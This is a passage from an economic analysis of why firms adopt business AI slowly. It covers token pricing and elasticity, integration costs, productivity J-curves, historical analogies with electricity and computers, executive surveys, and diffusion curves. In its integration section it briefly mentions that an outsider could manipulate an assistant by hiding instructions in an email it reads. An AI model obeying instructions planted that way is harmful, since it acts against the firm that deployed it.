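An average price like this can fall without any vendor changing its price list. If a firm moves half of its input tokens from a $5 model to a $2 model, its average price drops by 30%. In 2026, OpenAI cut the price of one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, by 80%, and Anthropic announced cuts too. Usage also shifted to cheaper models. Some firms made them the default for staff, and the frontier models' share of tokens fell from a peak of 53% in August to 45% in early September. Longer agent tasks also lowered the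 average, because much of the text agents read is cached and billed at a discount.

*Addressing myths on business AI spend* (Kharazian, December 2026), by Ramp's economist, gives price cuts most of the credit and disputes the idea that firms are trading down. Frontier models account for 25% of a firm's AI spending in the month it first spends $100 on AI, and 64% by month 21. This is consistent with their falling share of tokens, because frontier tokens cost so much more that they can account for most of the spending with fewer than half of the tokens. It is weaker evidence that a typical firm will move towards expensive models, because the firms that had reached month 21 by late 2026 started no later than early 2025 and are probably keener on AI than firms starting now.

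Commentators paid a lot of attention to a fall in spending among the heaviest users in August, when Ramp's top 1% of firms cut their monthly AI spending per employee by 9.7%, from $7,976 to $7,205. Ramp had first put the July figure at about $7,400 and raised it when late transactions arrived. Against that original figure, the August drop would have been less than 3%, and the August figure did not yet include its own late transactions. Many engineers also take holidays in August, which may have reduced spending. By October the figure had risen to $10,200. Spending per employee dipped again in November for heavy, middling and typical spenders, which Kharazian thinks may be due to the Thanksgiving holiday.

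Average prices have only recently begun to fall. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) examines OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers buy access to hundreds of models. The price of the cheapest model as capable as GPT-4 had fallen about 1,000-fold in two years, yet the average price buyers paid per token stayed roughly level through 2025. Buyers chose better models over smaller bills. Ramp's customers seem to have taken some of the gains as savings in 2026, although they are a different group from OpenRouter's customers.

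### How demand responds to price

Economists measure this response by the price elasticity of demand, the percentage change in the quantity bought when the price rises by 1%. At an elasticity of −1, a price cut leaves total spending unchanged, because customers buy proportionally more. If demand responds more strongly, spending rises as the price falls. People debating AI call this the Jevons paradox, after the economist who noticed that more efficient steam engines had increased the use of coal.

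Demirer and colleagues estimated the price elasticity of demand by comparing companies that host the same open model, which anyone may run. The quality is identical, so day-to-day price differences should show how buyers respond to price. A 1% lower price was associated with about 1.1% more tokens used. If the whole market behaved this way, a 41% price cut would raise usage by about 80% and spending by about 6%.

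That estimate is probably too high for the market as a whole. When a developer switches to a cheaper host of the same model, demand for that host rises but total demand does not, and OpenRouter's software makes some of these switches automatically. Demirer and colleagues therefore conclude that the Jevons paradox is unlikely to operate in the short run, but they say it could over longer periods, because firms take time to decide how much AI to use. *State of AI* (2026), a larger study of the same marketplace, also finds that overall demand responds weakly to price, though some very cheap models attracted so many new uses that total consumption rose.

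Ramp's customers behaved much as a price elasticity near −1 predicts. Their token use rose in August and September 2026 while their spending on tokens stayed flat, which Ramp had not seen before. In October, they used over a quarter more tokens and spent almost the same amount.

Estimates of a much stronger response to price usually include the effects of other changes. Rogelberg cites a brief by the consulting firm Bain, which found that token costs halved in a year while consumption grew by 450%. If price were the only cause, the elasticity would be about −2.5. But coding agents also became far better that year, so firms would have bought more tokens even at the old price. The same objection applies to OpenRouter, where weekly volume rose from 12 billion tokens in February 2024 to 164 trillion in October 2026, according to *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026).

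If price were the main barrier for businesses that don't yet pay for AI, the cuts of 2026 should have brought many of them in. In Ramp's data, the share of businesses paying for AI rose from 50.6% in April to the 56% that TechInformed (2026) reported for July, but only to 56.8% in October. Much of the price fall came after 1 August, with OpenAI's average price down 38% and Anthropic's down 22% by early September. The share therefore grew faster before the steepest cuts than after them.

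The test covered only three months, and Ramp's pool of customers grew during that time, which may have changed the mix. Small firms would also normally start with licences, which cheaper tokens may not make cheaper. But two other facts support the same conclusion. Several vendors offer free chatbots, and the Census Bureau's question counts free use, yet about three quarters of American firms still answer that they do not use AI or do not know. Open models cost about 90% less than closed ones with similar test scores, but only 3.6% of the businesses on Ramp's platform had adopted them by September, measured by payments to platforms that offer a choice of models. Buyers may doubt the quality, security or support of the cheap models, but they are evidently not choosing on price alone.

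Price seems to matter most for how much heavy users consume, and very little for whether a firm starts using generative AI. Managers' views are broadly consistent with this. In December, *New report claims that while insufficient budget is the biggest barrier* (Hale, 2026) reported that budget was the most common obstacle to expanding AI, but that most managers did not think more money would solve the problem and blamed data and misaligned priorities instead.

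### The work of integration

Integration starts with access to data. An assistant that answers questions about a firm's contracts has to find them, and in many firms they sit in several systems and several versions, with nobody sure which is current. The firm then has to decide who may see what. A salary spreadsheet saved years ago in a shared folder with loose permissions may do no harm while nobody knows it is there, but an assistant that searches every folder will find it when someone asks about pay. *The Deployment Wall* (Costa, 2026) cites evidence that most corporate connections to generative AI lack single sign-on, the system through which firms normally control each employee's access.

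The firm must next connect the assistant to older software, such as an accounting package that wasn't designed for other programs to use. It needs a security review to check where its data goes and whether an outsider could manipulate the assistant, for instance by hiding instructions in an email it will read. The firm also has to test the product on its own documents and teach staff what it does badly. Afterwards, somebody must keep all of this working as the other systems change and the vendor replaces the model.

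Sound public figures for the cost of these steps are scarce. The table gives an invented but plausible breakdown for the hypothetical firm, with every hour at $50:

| Step | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Data access and permissions | 500 | $25,000 |
| Links to existing software | 400 | $20,000 |
| Security review | 200 | $10,000 |
| Testing | 300 | $15,000 |
| Training (three hours for each of 200 staff) | 600 | $30,000 |
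| Total | 2,000 | $100,000 |

If yearly maintenance adds a fifth of the cost of the technical work, or $14,000, the yearly gain falls from $48,000 to $34,000, and payback takes almost three years instead of two.

A chatbot in a browser window avoids most of this cost. Staff need training and some rules about confidential data, but they copy text in and out by hand, so the chatbot needs no links to other systems. If it saved as much time as the integrated assistant, it would recover the $30,000 spent on training in about seven months. It will usually save less, but it can save much less and still be the better purchase. That probably helps explain why organisations in *The GenAI Divide* kept general chatbots so much more often than specialised tools.

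Costa goes further and argues that integration and the organisational work around it, not the quality of the models, now decide whether AI projects succeed. In this account a project has to pass six stages: choosing a model, integration, governance, redesigning work, adoption by staff and measurable value. Even moderate losses at each stage leave few successful projects. If 60% pass each one, for example, fewer than 5% pass all six, which matches the famous claim that 95% of pilots fail. But a different pass rate would match a different figure, so the match doesn't support the account, and the 95% figure is itself unreliable. Costa also works for HCLTech, which sells this kind of work, and labels the chart of where the effort goes as illustrative.

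Costa's claim that the leading models are now nearly interchangeable also conflicts with Epoch AI's tests on real work, in which Fable 5.2 did far better than GPT-6.2 Astra. A firm that chose the weaker model would have more errors to correct, even if it had connected the product well to its systems. The list of steps is still useful, because a capable model that cannot reach the firm's contracts cannot answer questions about them.

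Firms' total budgets suggest that most have not yet paid for much integration. In March 2026, economists at the Atlanta Fed and several universities asked American executives for their firms' full AI spending, including hardware, training and IT support as well as subscriptions (Barrero, Bloom and colleagues, 2026, *How Much Are Firms Spending on AI*). The average, weighted by employment, was $1,358 per employee in 2025, and executives expected $2,068 in 2026. But more than half of the firms expected to spend $200 or less.

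The hypothetical firm spends $860 per employee in its first year, $360 on licences and $500 on integration. A firm with $200 per employee can buy licences for about half of its staff and has nothing left for integration. Most firms therefore have never tried integration. They may have judged in advance that it would not be worth the cost, or they may never have considered it, and their budgets do not show which.

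### Small firms

Much of the integration cost is the same whatever the size of the firm. In the breakdown above, $70,000 goes on technical work that does not depend on the number of staff, and $150 per person on training. With the same gain of $240 per person per year, payback depends heavily on size:

| Employees | Payback time |
|---|---|
| 20 | 15 years |
| 50 | 6.5 years |
| 200 | 2.1 years |
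| 1,000 | 11 months |
| 5,000 | 8 months |

The table exaggerates the advantage of large firms, because they have more systems to connect and stricter security rules. If the technical work grew in proportion to staff, large firms would have no advantage. The true advantage is presumably somewhere between zero and what the table shows.

A firm of four would need over 70 years to recover the cost of integrating AI, so very small firms would hardly use AI if every use required integration. But in the Census Bureau's survey, firms with one to four employees are slightly more likely to use it than those with five to nineteen, and more than half as likely as those with 250 or more. The owner of a four-person business can use a chatbot without a security review, and may be the only person whose permissions matter. Large firms may also report more use because they have more people who might use AI.

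Integration cost is therefore a poor explanation of why a firm uses no AI, but a better one of why use stays shallow. The most common uses, writing and looking things up, need no connection to the firm's systems, while uses in accounts, purchasing and production do. Fixed costs would explain the large buyers of ChatGPT Enterprise and the higher spending per employee that Barrero and colleagues find at larger firms, although large firms also have more money to experiment with.

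### Vendors that do the installing

Microsoft has set up a $2.5 billion division, Frontier Co., to supply forward-deployed engineers, who work inside a customer's business to get the product running. It also has about 500,000 partner firms, many of which resell, install and adapt its software. According to Millward, Microsoft's finance chief said the new division would also help customers understand licences and metered pricing. This spending suggests that Microsoft expects customers to need substantial help installing its products.

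This is good evidence that installation is difficult, but the product may still be at fault, since one that works only after an engineer has spent months adapting it is arguably unfinished. A later version of the study by Demirer and colleagues, quoted by asator in *KI ist anders*, describes the applications that turn models into usable products as still "in their infancy" outside a few industries. On that view, the engineers are doing by hand what software will later do, which is typical of an early-stage category. Engineers on site also help the vendor sell more tokens and make it harder for the customer to leave, so Microsoft might pay for some of them even if installation were easy.

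Such engineers will mostly go to large customers. The hypothetical firm's $72,000 a year in licence fees would not cover one engineer's salary for long. Smaller firms depend on resellers. Wayne Roye of Troinet, a New York reseller, told CRN that building a system that solves a repetitive problem the same way every time was more valuable than customising agents for each organisation. If ten similar firms split the $70,000 cost of technical work, a firm with 50 employees would pay $7,000 for it and recover its costs in about 1.2 years instead of 6.5.

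## Reorganising work and the delay before gains appear

The adoption rule values each hour that AI frees at $50, which assumes that staff fill it with work worth that much. If staff at the hypothetical firm use only 80% of their one freed hour a month for such work, the yearly gain after licence fees halves to $24,000 and payback takes 50 months instead of 25. At 60%, the value of the freed time only covers the licence. An hour a month is also only about three minutes per working day, which is hard to use for anything.

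### Why faster people need not make a faster firm

Even well-used hours may not speed up a firm, because most of its work passes through several people. Suppose a client proposal takes ten working days: two for writing, one for a manager's approval, and seven for pricing, legal checks and other steps. If AI halves the writing time, the client waits nine days, only 10% less. If AI wrote the proposal instantly, the client would still wait eight days.

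The manager's desk can cancel the gain altogether. Say the manager can approve 25 proposals a week and the writers used to send 20. If proposals arrive irregularly and some take longer to read than others, the simplest model in queueing theory gives

average time at the desk in weeks = 1 ÷ (25 − proposals arriving per week)

With 20 proposals arriving a week, the delay is a fifth of a week, or one working day. If the faster writers send 24, it is five working days. The firm then sends out 20% more proposals, but each client waits 13 days instead of ten. If the writers sent 30, the backlog would grow every week and the firm would still send out only 25.

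Buying the writers a better model would not help. The firm could let them send standard proposals without approval, or give the manager a tool that finds unusual clauses, but someone has to notice the queue and have the authority to change the rule. Peck quotes a workplace consultant, Brian Elliott, who sees the same problem in software, where AI has sped up writing code but not working out what to do with it.

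### Electric factories

Electricity is the classic case of a technology that brought gains only after its users had rearranged their work. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the motion to the machines. Owners had to place machines where the shafts ran and stop the whole plant to alter one department. *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, drawing on the work of the economic historian Paul David, recounts that many owners at first replaced the steam engine with an electric motor but kept the shafts and belts.

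*General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) describes the next two ways factories used electric motors. Under "group drive", several motors each turned a section of shaft that powered a group of machines. Under "unit drive", which spread in the 1920s, every machine had its own motor. Owners no longer needed heavy shafts, so they could build lighter, single-storey factories and arrange the machines in the order of the work. Materials moved faster, and a change in one department no longer stopped the others. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, judges that the energy savings mattered less than the extra output from the same capital and labour.

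Owners put off building new factories because a new factory had to earn back its full cost, while an old one that still worked had only to cover its running costs. Electricity from central power stations also did not become much cheaper until after about 1914. Electric motors supplied just over half of the power used in American manufacturing in 1919 and nearly 80% in 1929. Total factor productivity in manufacturing (output relative to labour and capital together) had grown by less than 1% a year for some three decades. In the 1920s it grew by more than 5% a year, and growth accelerated in 13 of 14 major industry groups.

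Using an AI assistant to draft the same report for the same chain of approvals is rather like using an electric motor to turn a factory's old shafts. The comparison also suggests that firms whose existing way of working is still good enough will wait longest. It is less useful for predicting how long they will wait, because a firm can abolish an approval step without demolishing a building. AI may therefore take years rather than the decades that electricity took.

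Electricity was only one cause of the productivity surge of the 1920s. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and industrial wages, relative to prices, were 50 to 70% higher after 1920 than a decade earlier. Employers hired more selectively, and worker turnover fell. David and Wright think the surge needed both electrification and these changes in the labour market, along with a good climate for investment. If they are right, cheap electric motors would have taken even longer to raise productivity if labour had stayed cheap.

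### The computer puzzle

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote that "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (David, 2000) estimates that American total factor productivity growth fell from about 1.4% a year between 1929 and 1966 to 0.04% a year between 1966 and 1989.

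David grouped the explanations for why computers had not raised productivity more into three: the statistics missed the gains, enthusiasts had oversold computers, or the gains were real but would arrive only after a long and costly transition. Almost the same three positions appear in the debate about AI. David held the third view, and growth in output per hour did pick up from 1997. But he also cited a simpler explanation from the economist Daniel Sichel, who calculated that computers and software were still such a small part of the economy that they could add only about a quarter of a percentage point a year to growth.

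David warned that the gains from such a transition are not assured, although the recovery of the late 1990s is often presented as showing that patience was justified. He cautioned that firms may spend years on methods that turn out to be dead ends. Expert systems were one such dead end, which firms abandoned around 1990 even though the systems would also have looked like an early-stage technology in 1985.

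### The productivity J-curve

*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) models the slow transition. The redesign of work and the training that a general-purpose technology requires have lasting value, but accountants and statisticians mostly record them as ordinary wages, so an adopting firm seems to produce less with the same labour.

A hypothetical firm has a constant staff and an output of 100 a year. For two years it uses 5% of staff time to redesign its work, and the redesign then raises output to 104.

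| Year | Output sold | Value of redesign work | True output | Growth in measured productivity | Growth in true productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 0 | 100 | | |
| 1 | 95 | 5 | 100 | −5% | 0 |
| 2 | 95 | 5 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 104 | 0 | 104 | +9.5% | +4% |
| 4 | 104 | 0 | 104 | 0 | 0 |

Measured productivity is too low in years 1 and 2, and its growth in year 3 is more than twice the true figure, because the statistics count the gains from the redesign but not the firm's investment in it. The firm gave up 10 units of output and gains 4 a year from year 3, so it breaks even halfway through year 5.

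The true output column applies only if the redesign works. If it fails, the firm has lost 10 units of output, but its year 2 accounts look the same as if the redesign had succeeded.

Redesign on this scale would take 5% of staff time for one year at the hypothetical firm, which costs $1 million, ten times the cost of integration. To recover that cost within three years, the firm would need the redesign to free about 2.8 more useful hours per person per month, on top of the one hour that the assistant frees now. The finance director could not learn from a pilot of the assistant whether that is realistic.

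Nobody records the hidden investment, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues infer it from share prices. If investors value a firm by $3 more for each extra dollar of computers it owns, the other $2 presumably reflects the training and redesign that came with them (and some adjustment costs). After correcting for the hidden investment that accompanies software and computer hardware, they estimate that the level of American productivity was 11.3% above the official figure at the end of 2004 and 15.9% above it at the end of 2017. The correction for AI was still small.

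The method relies on investors being right. During a boom in AI shares, it would count their optimism as evidence of hidden investment, so a correction based on 2026 prices would be almost no use in answering people who think those prices are too high. *Canaries in the Gold Mine* (Babina, He and Jiang, 2026) avoids this problem by looking for the hidden asset in workers' job descriptions. It traces productivity gains from AI to durable, firm-specific knowledge that staff build up by doing the work.

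### A dip in real factories

McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, tested directly for a J-curve. With the Census Bureau, they collected data on AI use in American factories for 2017 and 2021 and linked them to the factories' performance. Factories one standard deviation higher on an index of AI use had about 1.3% lower total factor productivity. A second method, which isolates factories whose adoption depended on outside circumstances, gave a loss of roughly 44%, although the researchers warn that this applies only to those marginal adopters. Early adopters later grew faster. Among younger factories, a one-standard-deviation difference in AI use was associated with about 2% more growth in output per worker between 2017 and 2021.

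The losses were real, not a measurement error. Factories held more half-finished goods, bought robots and cut staff. Older plants lost the most, and about half of their loss came from abandoning structured management practices that had worked well. In the table above, this would make some of the missing 5 units a loss rather than an investment.

The study offers only limited evidence about chatbots. Its data come from before generative AI, when factories used AI mostly to predict and inspect. The later growth was also measured among plants that survived, so the average adopter did worse than the average survivor. Still, the study shows that a dip followed by growth can occur with AI, and that established firms suffer the largest losses at first.

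### Returns so far

Executives report that AI has had very little effect so far. Yotzov and colleagues, working with central banks in the US, UK and Germany and a university in Australia, asked nearly 6,000 executives the same questions between November 2025 and January 2026. Over the previous three years, 89% had seen no effect from AI on sales per employee and more than 90% had seen none on employment. If those shares include the 31% of firms that do not use AI, about one in six firms that do use it had seen a change in sales per employee.

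Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 750 American finance executives at about the same time for *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*. The executives estimated that AI had raised output per worker by an average of 1.8% in 2025. But when the researchers calculated the gain from the changes in revenue and staff that the executives attributed to AI, they got about 0.8% in finance and other high-skill services and 0.4% elsewhere.

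| Source | Who answered | Effect so far | Expected effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yotzov and colleagues | Nearly 6,000 executives in four countries | 89% saw none on productivity in three years | Productivity up 1.4% in the next three years |
| Baslandze and colleagues | Nearly 750 finance executives in the US | Productivity up 1.8% in 2025 as perceived, 0.4% to 0.8% by revenue | Up 3.0% in 2026 as perceived |
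| Tinkoff and colleagues | 1,719 people, mostly at firms using AI | 37% saw some effect on operating profit | 39% expect AI to shrink their workforce within a year |

The surveys are more consistent than they seem. If 11% of firms gained an average of 5% and the rest gained nothing, the average gain across all firms would be 0.55%, which is about what the finance executives' revenue figures imply.

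Baslandze and colleagues think perceived gains are larger than those calculated from revenue because revenue takes time to follow. That is possible, since a better product may not win customers until the following year. But the programmers in METR's trial also perceived a gain, even though they had slowed down. If revenue was merely late, the gain calculated from it in 2026 should approach the 1.8% that executives perceived in 2025. A persistent gap would suggest that executives overestimate what AI does.

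Executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues predict that over the next three years AI will raise productivity by 1.4% (2.25% in the US), raise output by 0.8% and cut employment by 0.7%. At the hypothetical firm, a 1.4% productivity gain would be about 2.3 useful hours per person per month, more than double what the assistant frees. Such forecasts should be discounted, because in McKinsey's 2025 survey 32% of respondents expected AI to shrink their workforce within a year, and a year later only 14% reported that it had. If executives overestimate productivity gains by a similar factor, the 1.4% becomes about 0.6%, or 0.2% a year.

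In McKinsey's survey, about four in ten respondents whose organisations use AI in supply chains, service operations or manufacturing said it had cut costs there. These savings may not show up in a company's total if they are small or if another department spends more. Only 6% of respondents credited AI with at least 5% of operating profit and called its value significant, the same share as in 2025.

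### The national debate

The debate over the national figures is about small numbers on both sides. Baslandze and colleagues note that some economists credit AI with part of the rise in American productivity in 2024 and 2025, though its share is unclear. Torsten Slok finds flat margins and revenue per worker outside the big technology firms, which points the other way. Lichtenberg (2026), in *AI’s boost to the U.S. economy is nearing its peak, Goldman says*, reports Slok's finding alongside the view of Goldman Sachs, which sees a boost but expects it to fade. Both can be right, because building data centres adds to national output whether or not the firms that rent them become more productive.

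Slok's averages could hardly show a gain yet. *From the firm- to the application-level* (2026) cites a study by Hunt and colleagues in which only 11% of S&P 500 firms had integrated AI deeply into their business processes. If each of those firms had raised its revenue per worker by 3%, the index average would have risen by only about 0.3%. The flat averages are therefore good evidence against large, widespread gains, but they can't be used to judge the firms that have gone furthest in adopting AI.

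### Most adopters have not begun to reorganise

The J-curve, though often cited, is the wrong explanation for why most firms that use AI are not yet more productive, because the productivity dip it describes requires an investment. Tabarrok reports from the Census Bureau's supplement that 64% of adopters changed nothing about the business to use AI. Fifteen percent trained existing staff, 15% built new workflows, and just over 1% hired anyone with AI skills.

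About a fifth of American firms used AI at the time, so roughly 3% of all firms had built new workflows around it. Weighted by employment, the share would be about 5% if large adopters were no more likely than small ones to have done so. If these firms had all put 5% of staff time into redesign, this unmeasured investment would have lowered measured national output by about a quarter of one percent, which is too little to hide a boom.

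The remaining kind of delay is simpler: most firms have not yet made the investment that would produce a dip, let alone a gain. This fits the early-stage explanation, but it fits product failure equally well, since a firm that expects little from a tool has no reason to reorganise its work around it.

### Does reorganising pay?

In *The Enterprise AI Playbook*, Pereira, Graylin and Brynjolfsson (2026) explain what separates good results from bad: "The difference was never the AI model. It was always the organization." They draw on case studies of companies that are creating value with AI, which can show how those companies succeeded but not how many others redesigned their work in the same way and gained nothing. Brynjolfsson is also the economist who developed the J-curve.

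In McKinsey's survey, nearly three quarters of the 92 high performers (the 6% described above) had fundamentally redesigned workflows because of AI, compared with a quarter of the other 1,429 respondents. This implies that roughly 425 respondents' organisations had redesigned workflows, and that about 68 of them, or 16%, were high performers. Among organisations that had not redesigned, the share was about 2%. Redesign and success clearly go together, but about five in six organisations that redesigned were not high performers.

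The survey also does not establish whether redesign or profit came first. A firm that profits from AI has the money and confidence to redesign more. The share of high performers reporting redesign rose from 55% to nearly three quarters in a year, while high performers' share of all respondents did not change. Proponents of the J-curve would answer that a year is too short to judge, and they may be right.

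Better evidence on earlier investment comes from *Organizational Technology Ladders*, which compares firms that faced more or less pressure from rival employers to offer remote work during the pandemic. When that pressure raised the share of a firm's hiring that was remote by ten percentage points, the share of its job advertisements mentioning generative AI was later 0.4 points higher. The effect was stronger in firms that afterwards ordered staff back to the office, presumably because remote work had suited them badly and they were keener to automate. In calls with investors, companies linked remote work to spending on data systems, cloud access and security, and they mentioned the same kinds of spending when discussing generative AI. These results do not show whether adopters profit from AI.

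### An experiment on finding uses

The most convincing test of returns is a field experiment, *Mapping AI into Production* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2026), on 515 fast-growing startups around the world. Every startup received access to leading models, credits to pay for them and technical training. A randomly chosen group also studied companies that had reorganised their production around AI, as examples of where to use it, while the others attended general entrepreneurship workshops, according to *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard.

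The startups that saw the examples found 44% more uses for AI, mostly in product development and strategy. They completed 12% more tasks, were 18% more likely to win paying customers and earned 1.9 times as much revenue. Their demand for outside capital was 39.5% lower, and their demand for labour was unchanged. One of them built a chain of AI tools that sorted contracts, checked compliance and priced bids, and went from no revenue to $40,000 during the ten-week programme.

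A firm has to discover where AI creates value in its production, which Kim and colleagues call the mapping problem. Firms earned more from the same products once they knew where to use them. That is hard to reconcile with the view that the products are simply not good enough. If a few case studies can produce that gain, many other firms are probably also held back by not knowing good uses.

The revenue gains were largest in the top tenth of startups, however, so the typical participant may have gained little. One good customer can also double revenues this small. Startups can also give a task to AI without taking it away from a department that has done it for twenty years. An insurance company that read the same cases would find uses for AI but would still have to reorganise its existing work, which is harder.

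New firms did well out of electricity for the same reason, since they could start with single-storey factories. *AI-Native Firms* looks for a similar pattern among American startups that raised their first money between 2020 and 2024. Startups built around AI were 25% smaller than others of the same age and industry, and their shares of managers and of entry-level staff were each about 15% smaller, yet investors valued them about as highly. That suggests more value per employee, but valuations are forecasts, and investors in those years were paying high prices for AI companies.

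### Hidden use and bad incentives

Employees can also save time without the firm benefiting. Suppose an accounts clerk at the hypothetical firm finds that a chatbot cuts the monthly report from six hours to one. The clerk has a reason to keep quiet, since telling the manager may bring more work or a smaller department, while saying nothing leaves five hours free. If the clerk does keep quiet, the clerk's productivity has risen a great deal, but the firm's has not changed and nobody else learns the method.

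Executives in the study by Yotzov and colleagues expect AI to reduce employment at their own firms, while American employees asked the same question expect it to rise by 0.5%. An employee who learned what the executives expect would have good reason to keep quiet about a tool that does half their job.

Workers may also keep quiet about using AI to protect their reputations. Reif, Larrick and Soll, of Duke University, ran four experiments with about 4,400 people for *Evidence of a Social Evaluation Penalty for Using AI* (2025). Participants who imagined using AI at work expected colleagues to think them lazier and less competent, and were less willing to mention it. Other participants judged workers who used AI more harshly than those who got other help or none. These were mostly judgements of invented people, and the penalty shrank when AI was plainly useful for the task, so it may fade as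 AI use becomes ordinary. Until then, staff surveys will miss some AI use, and firms that rely on staff to share good methods will hear of few.

Managers have their own reasons not to reorganise work. In the slow proposal example, if the legal department agreed to check only unusual clauses, clients would get an answer days earlier, and the sales department might earn $100,000 more a year. The lawyers would spend $20,000 worth of their time rewriting the rules, take the blame for any bad contract and perhaps lose a post. The firm would gain $80,000 in the first year, but the legal department would gain nothing. This is an organisational failure that a cheaper or better model does not fix. Somebody senior has to give the lawyers part of the gain or overrule them.

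Much of this resistance is a sensible response to how firms pay and promote people, although vendors such as Anthropic attribute it to a natural resistance to change. The people who decide on AI also feel less of the strain it causes. In McKinsey's survey, 47% of middle managers and individual staff reported a strain such as mental fatigue, stress or too much AI output to deal with, compared with 31% of executives and senior managers.

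Firms can make this worse by rewarding AI use. Uber's leaderboard of AI use helped to exhaust its budget. A firm would be more likely to learn about the five hours if it instead rewarded the clerk for a shorter report cycle and promised that no one would lose their job because of the time saved. The firm would then have to give up the saving in wages and find something useful for people to do.

### What would refute the delay

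The J-curve can be used to explain almost any productivity trend. A fall fits the dip, a flat period fits the bottom of the curve, and a rise fits the recovery. The theory does not specify how long the bottom lasts, so a vendor could keep promising an upturn for as long as customers kept paying. The explanation is useful only if its supporters state in advance what evidence they would accept as refuting it.

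The clearest test compares firms that bought similar tools at the same time. If those that redesigned their work in 2024 and 2025 are no more productive by 2028 than similar firms that changed nothing, the money spent on redesign brought no return. Better-run firms may be the ones that redesign, but a large company could rule out this explanation by introducing the new way of working in a randomly chosen half of its branches. If output per worker typically varies by 10% from branch to branch, a trial with 200 branches could reliably detect a gain of about 4%, but detecting the 1.4% that executives expect would take some 1,600.

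Hidden investment should also show up in working hours, training and consultants' bills. A firm that claims to be in the dip ought to be able to estimate how much staff time it spent on redesign. The 64% of adopters that changed nothing cannot be in the dip, so several more years of flat productivity at those firms would not be evidence for or against the J-curve. If many of them did reorganise and still saw no gains three or four years later, that would count against the theory.

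New firms could provide earlier evidence of whether AI brings gains, because they have few established ways of working to change. If startups built around AI do not eventually generate more revenue per employee than their rivals, old habits are a poor explanation for the lack of gains at other firms.

The executives' forecasts collected by Yotzov and colleagues run to about the end of 2028, so asking the same question again in early 2029 will show whether nine in ten still see no effect. A single firm can set its own deadline. If the hypothetical firm spends $1 million of staff time on redesign, it should write down beforehand that it expects 2.8 more useful hours per person per month, decide how to measure them, and stop if it cannot find at least half of that after a year or so.

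## How fast new technologies spread and why firms wait

Economists have three main explanations for why a useful technology takes years to reach most firms. Firms may learn how to use it from one another, which takes time. They may differ, so that the technology becomes profitable for some long before others. Or they may expect to gain from it today but still wait to buy because they expect a cheaper or better version next year. A slow start is normal under all three explanations, but they imply different ways to speed up adoption.

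### Learning from other users

In 1957 the economist Zvi Griliches showed that hybrid corn had spread across American farmland along an S-shaped curve. Its share of the land grew slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as it approached a ceiling that differed by region. Four years later Edwin Mansfield found similar curves for new machines in industries such as coal mining and steel.

The usual explanation works like an epidemic. A firm sees that the product works for a user, adopts it and becomes an example for others. At first there are few users to learn from, and at the end there are few firms left to persuade, so growth is fastest in the middle:

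growth in share per year = r × share × (1 − share ÷ ceiling)

The ceiling is the share of firms that will ever adopt, and r measures how strongly existing users draw in new ones. Solving this equation gives the logistic curve:

share = ceiling ÷ (1 + e^(−r × years since the midpoint))

The midpoint is when the share reaches half its ceiling, and e is about 2.718. Going from 10% to 90% of the ceiling takes 4.39 ÷ r years.

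If firms learn about a technology from its existing users, adoption keeps rising even if the product and its price never change, because the number of users to learn from keeps growing. With generative AI, firms are more likely to be learning about good uses than about its existence, since 86% of the British decision-makers in YouGov's poll were already familiar with AI. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, startups that studied other companies' methods found 44% more uses for the same tools.

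### Fitting the curve to American firms

If the ceiling is known, two observations are enough to calculate r. In Kent Applied's table, the share of American firms using AI rose from 17.3% in the two weeks to 16 November 2025 to 24.6% in the two weeks to 4 October 2026, with the Census Bureau's question worded the same way both times. r is the change in the natural logarithm of share ÷ (ceiling − share) between the two dates, divided by the time between them in years.

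If every firm will adopt in the end, the logarithm rises from −1.56 to −1.12 in 0.88 years, so r is about 0.50, and going from 10% to 90% of firms takes about 8.7 years. If only half of all firms will ever adopt, r is about 0.69, and going from 5% to 45% of firms, the same part of the curve, takes about 6.4 years.

Later and steadier figures change these results only slightly:

| Figures compared | Shares | Years from 10% to 90% of the ceiling if every firm adopts | Years if half ever adopt |
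|---|---|---|---|
| Single surveys, Nov 2025 and early Oct 2026 | 17.3% and 24.6% | 8.7 | 6.4 |
| Single surveys, Nov 2025 and 1 Nov 2026 (new wording) | 17.3% and 25.0% | 9.0 | 6.6 |
| Six-survey averages ending in Jan and Oct 2026 | 17.9% and 23.3% | 9.1 | 6.7 |
| Old question, Sept 2023 and late 2025 (Tabarrok) | 3.7% and about 10% | About 8 | About 8 |

The six-survey averages are the most reliable. The old question gives nearly the same speed for both ceilings because 10% is still far below either one.

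Two points cannot show whether AI is a slow product that every firm will eventually use or a faster one that suits only half of them. Both curves pass exactly through the observations, and they stay close together for another year or so. Using the six-survey averages, they predict:

| End of August | Share if every firm adopts in the end | Share if half ever adopt |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 33% | 31% |
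| 2028 | 44% | 38% |
| 2029 | 56% | 43% |
| 2031 | 77% | 48% |

A two-point gap in 2027 would be too small to settle the matter, since the Census Bureau has just reworded its question again, but the six-point gap in 2028 should be visible. The growth rate may give an earlier sign. A logistic curve is steepest at half its ceiling, so with a ceiling of 50%, growth would be fastest at 25%, where the share stood in November 2026. If growth slows from now on, a low ceiling becomes more likely, and if it keeps speeding up, the ceiling is probably well above 50%.

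Adoption was still accelerating in the latest surveys. Across the 24 surveys that used the November 2025 wording, the average share in successive twelve-week blocks was 17.9%, 18.9%, 20.8% and 23.3%, so it rose by about 1.0, 1.9 and 2.5 percentage points. A logistic curve also steepens at this stage, but much more slowly. If every firm eventually adopts, a logistic curve matching the first rise takes 14.7 years to go from 10% to 90%, while one matching the last rise takes 6.9 years. Assuming that only half of firms will ever adopt does not remove this acceleration.

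The simplest version of the learning account assumes a constant r, so something besides the number of users to learn from probably changed during 2026. It may have been the products, which improved a great deal, or the prices, which fell. A year is also too short to rule out a seasonal pattern.

### Firms that differ

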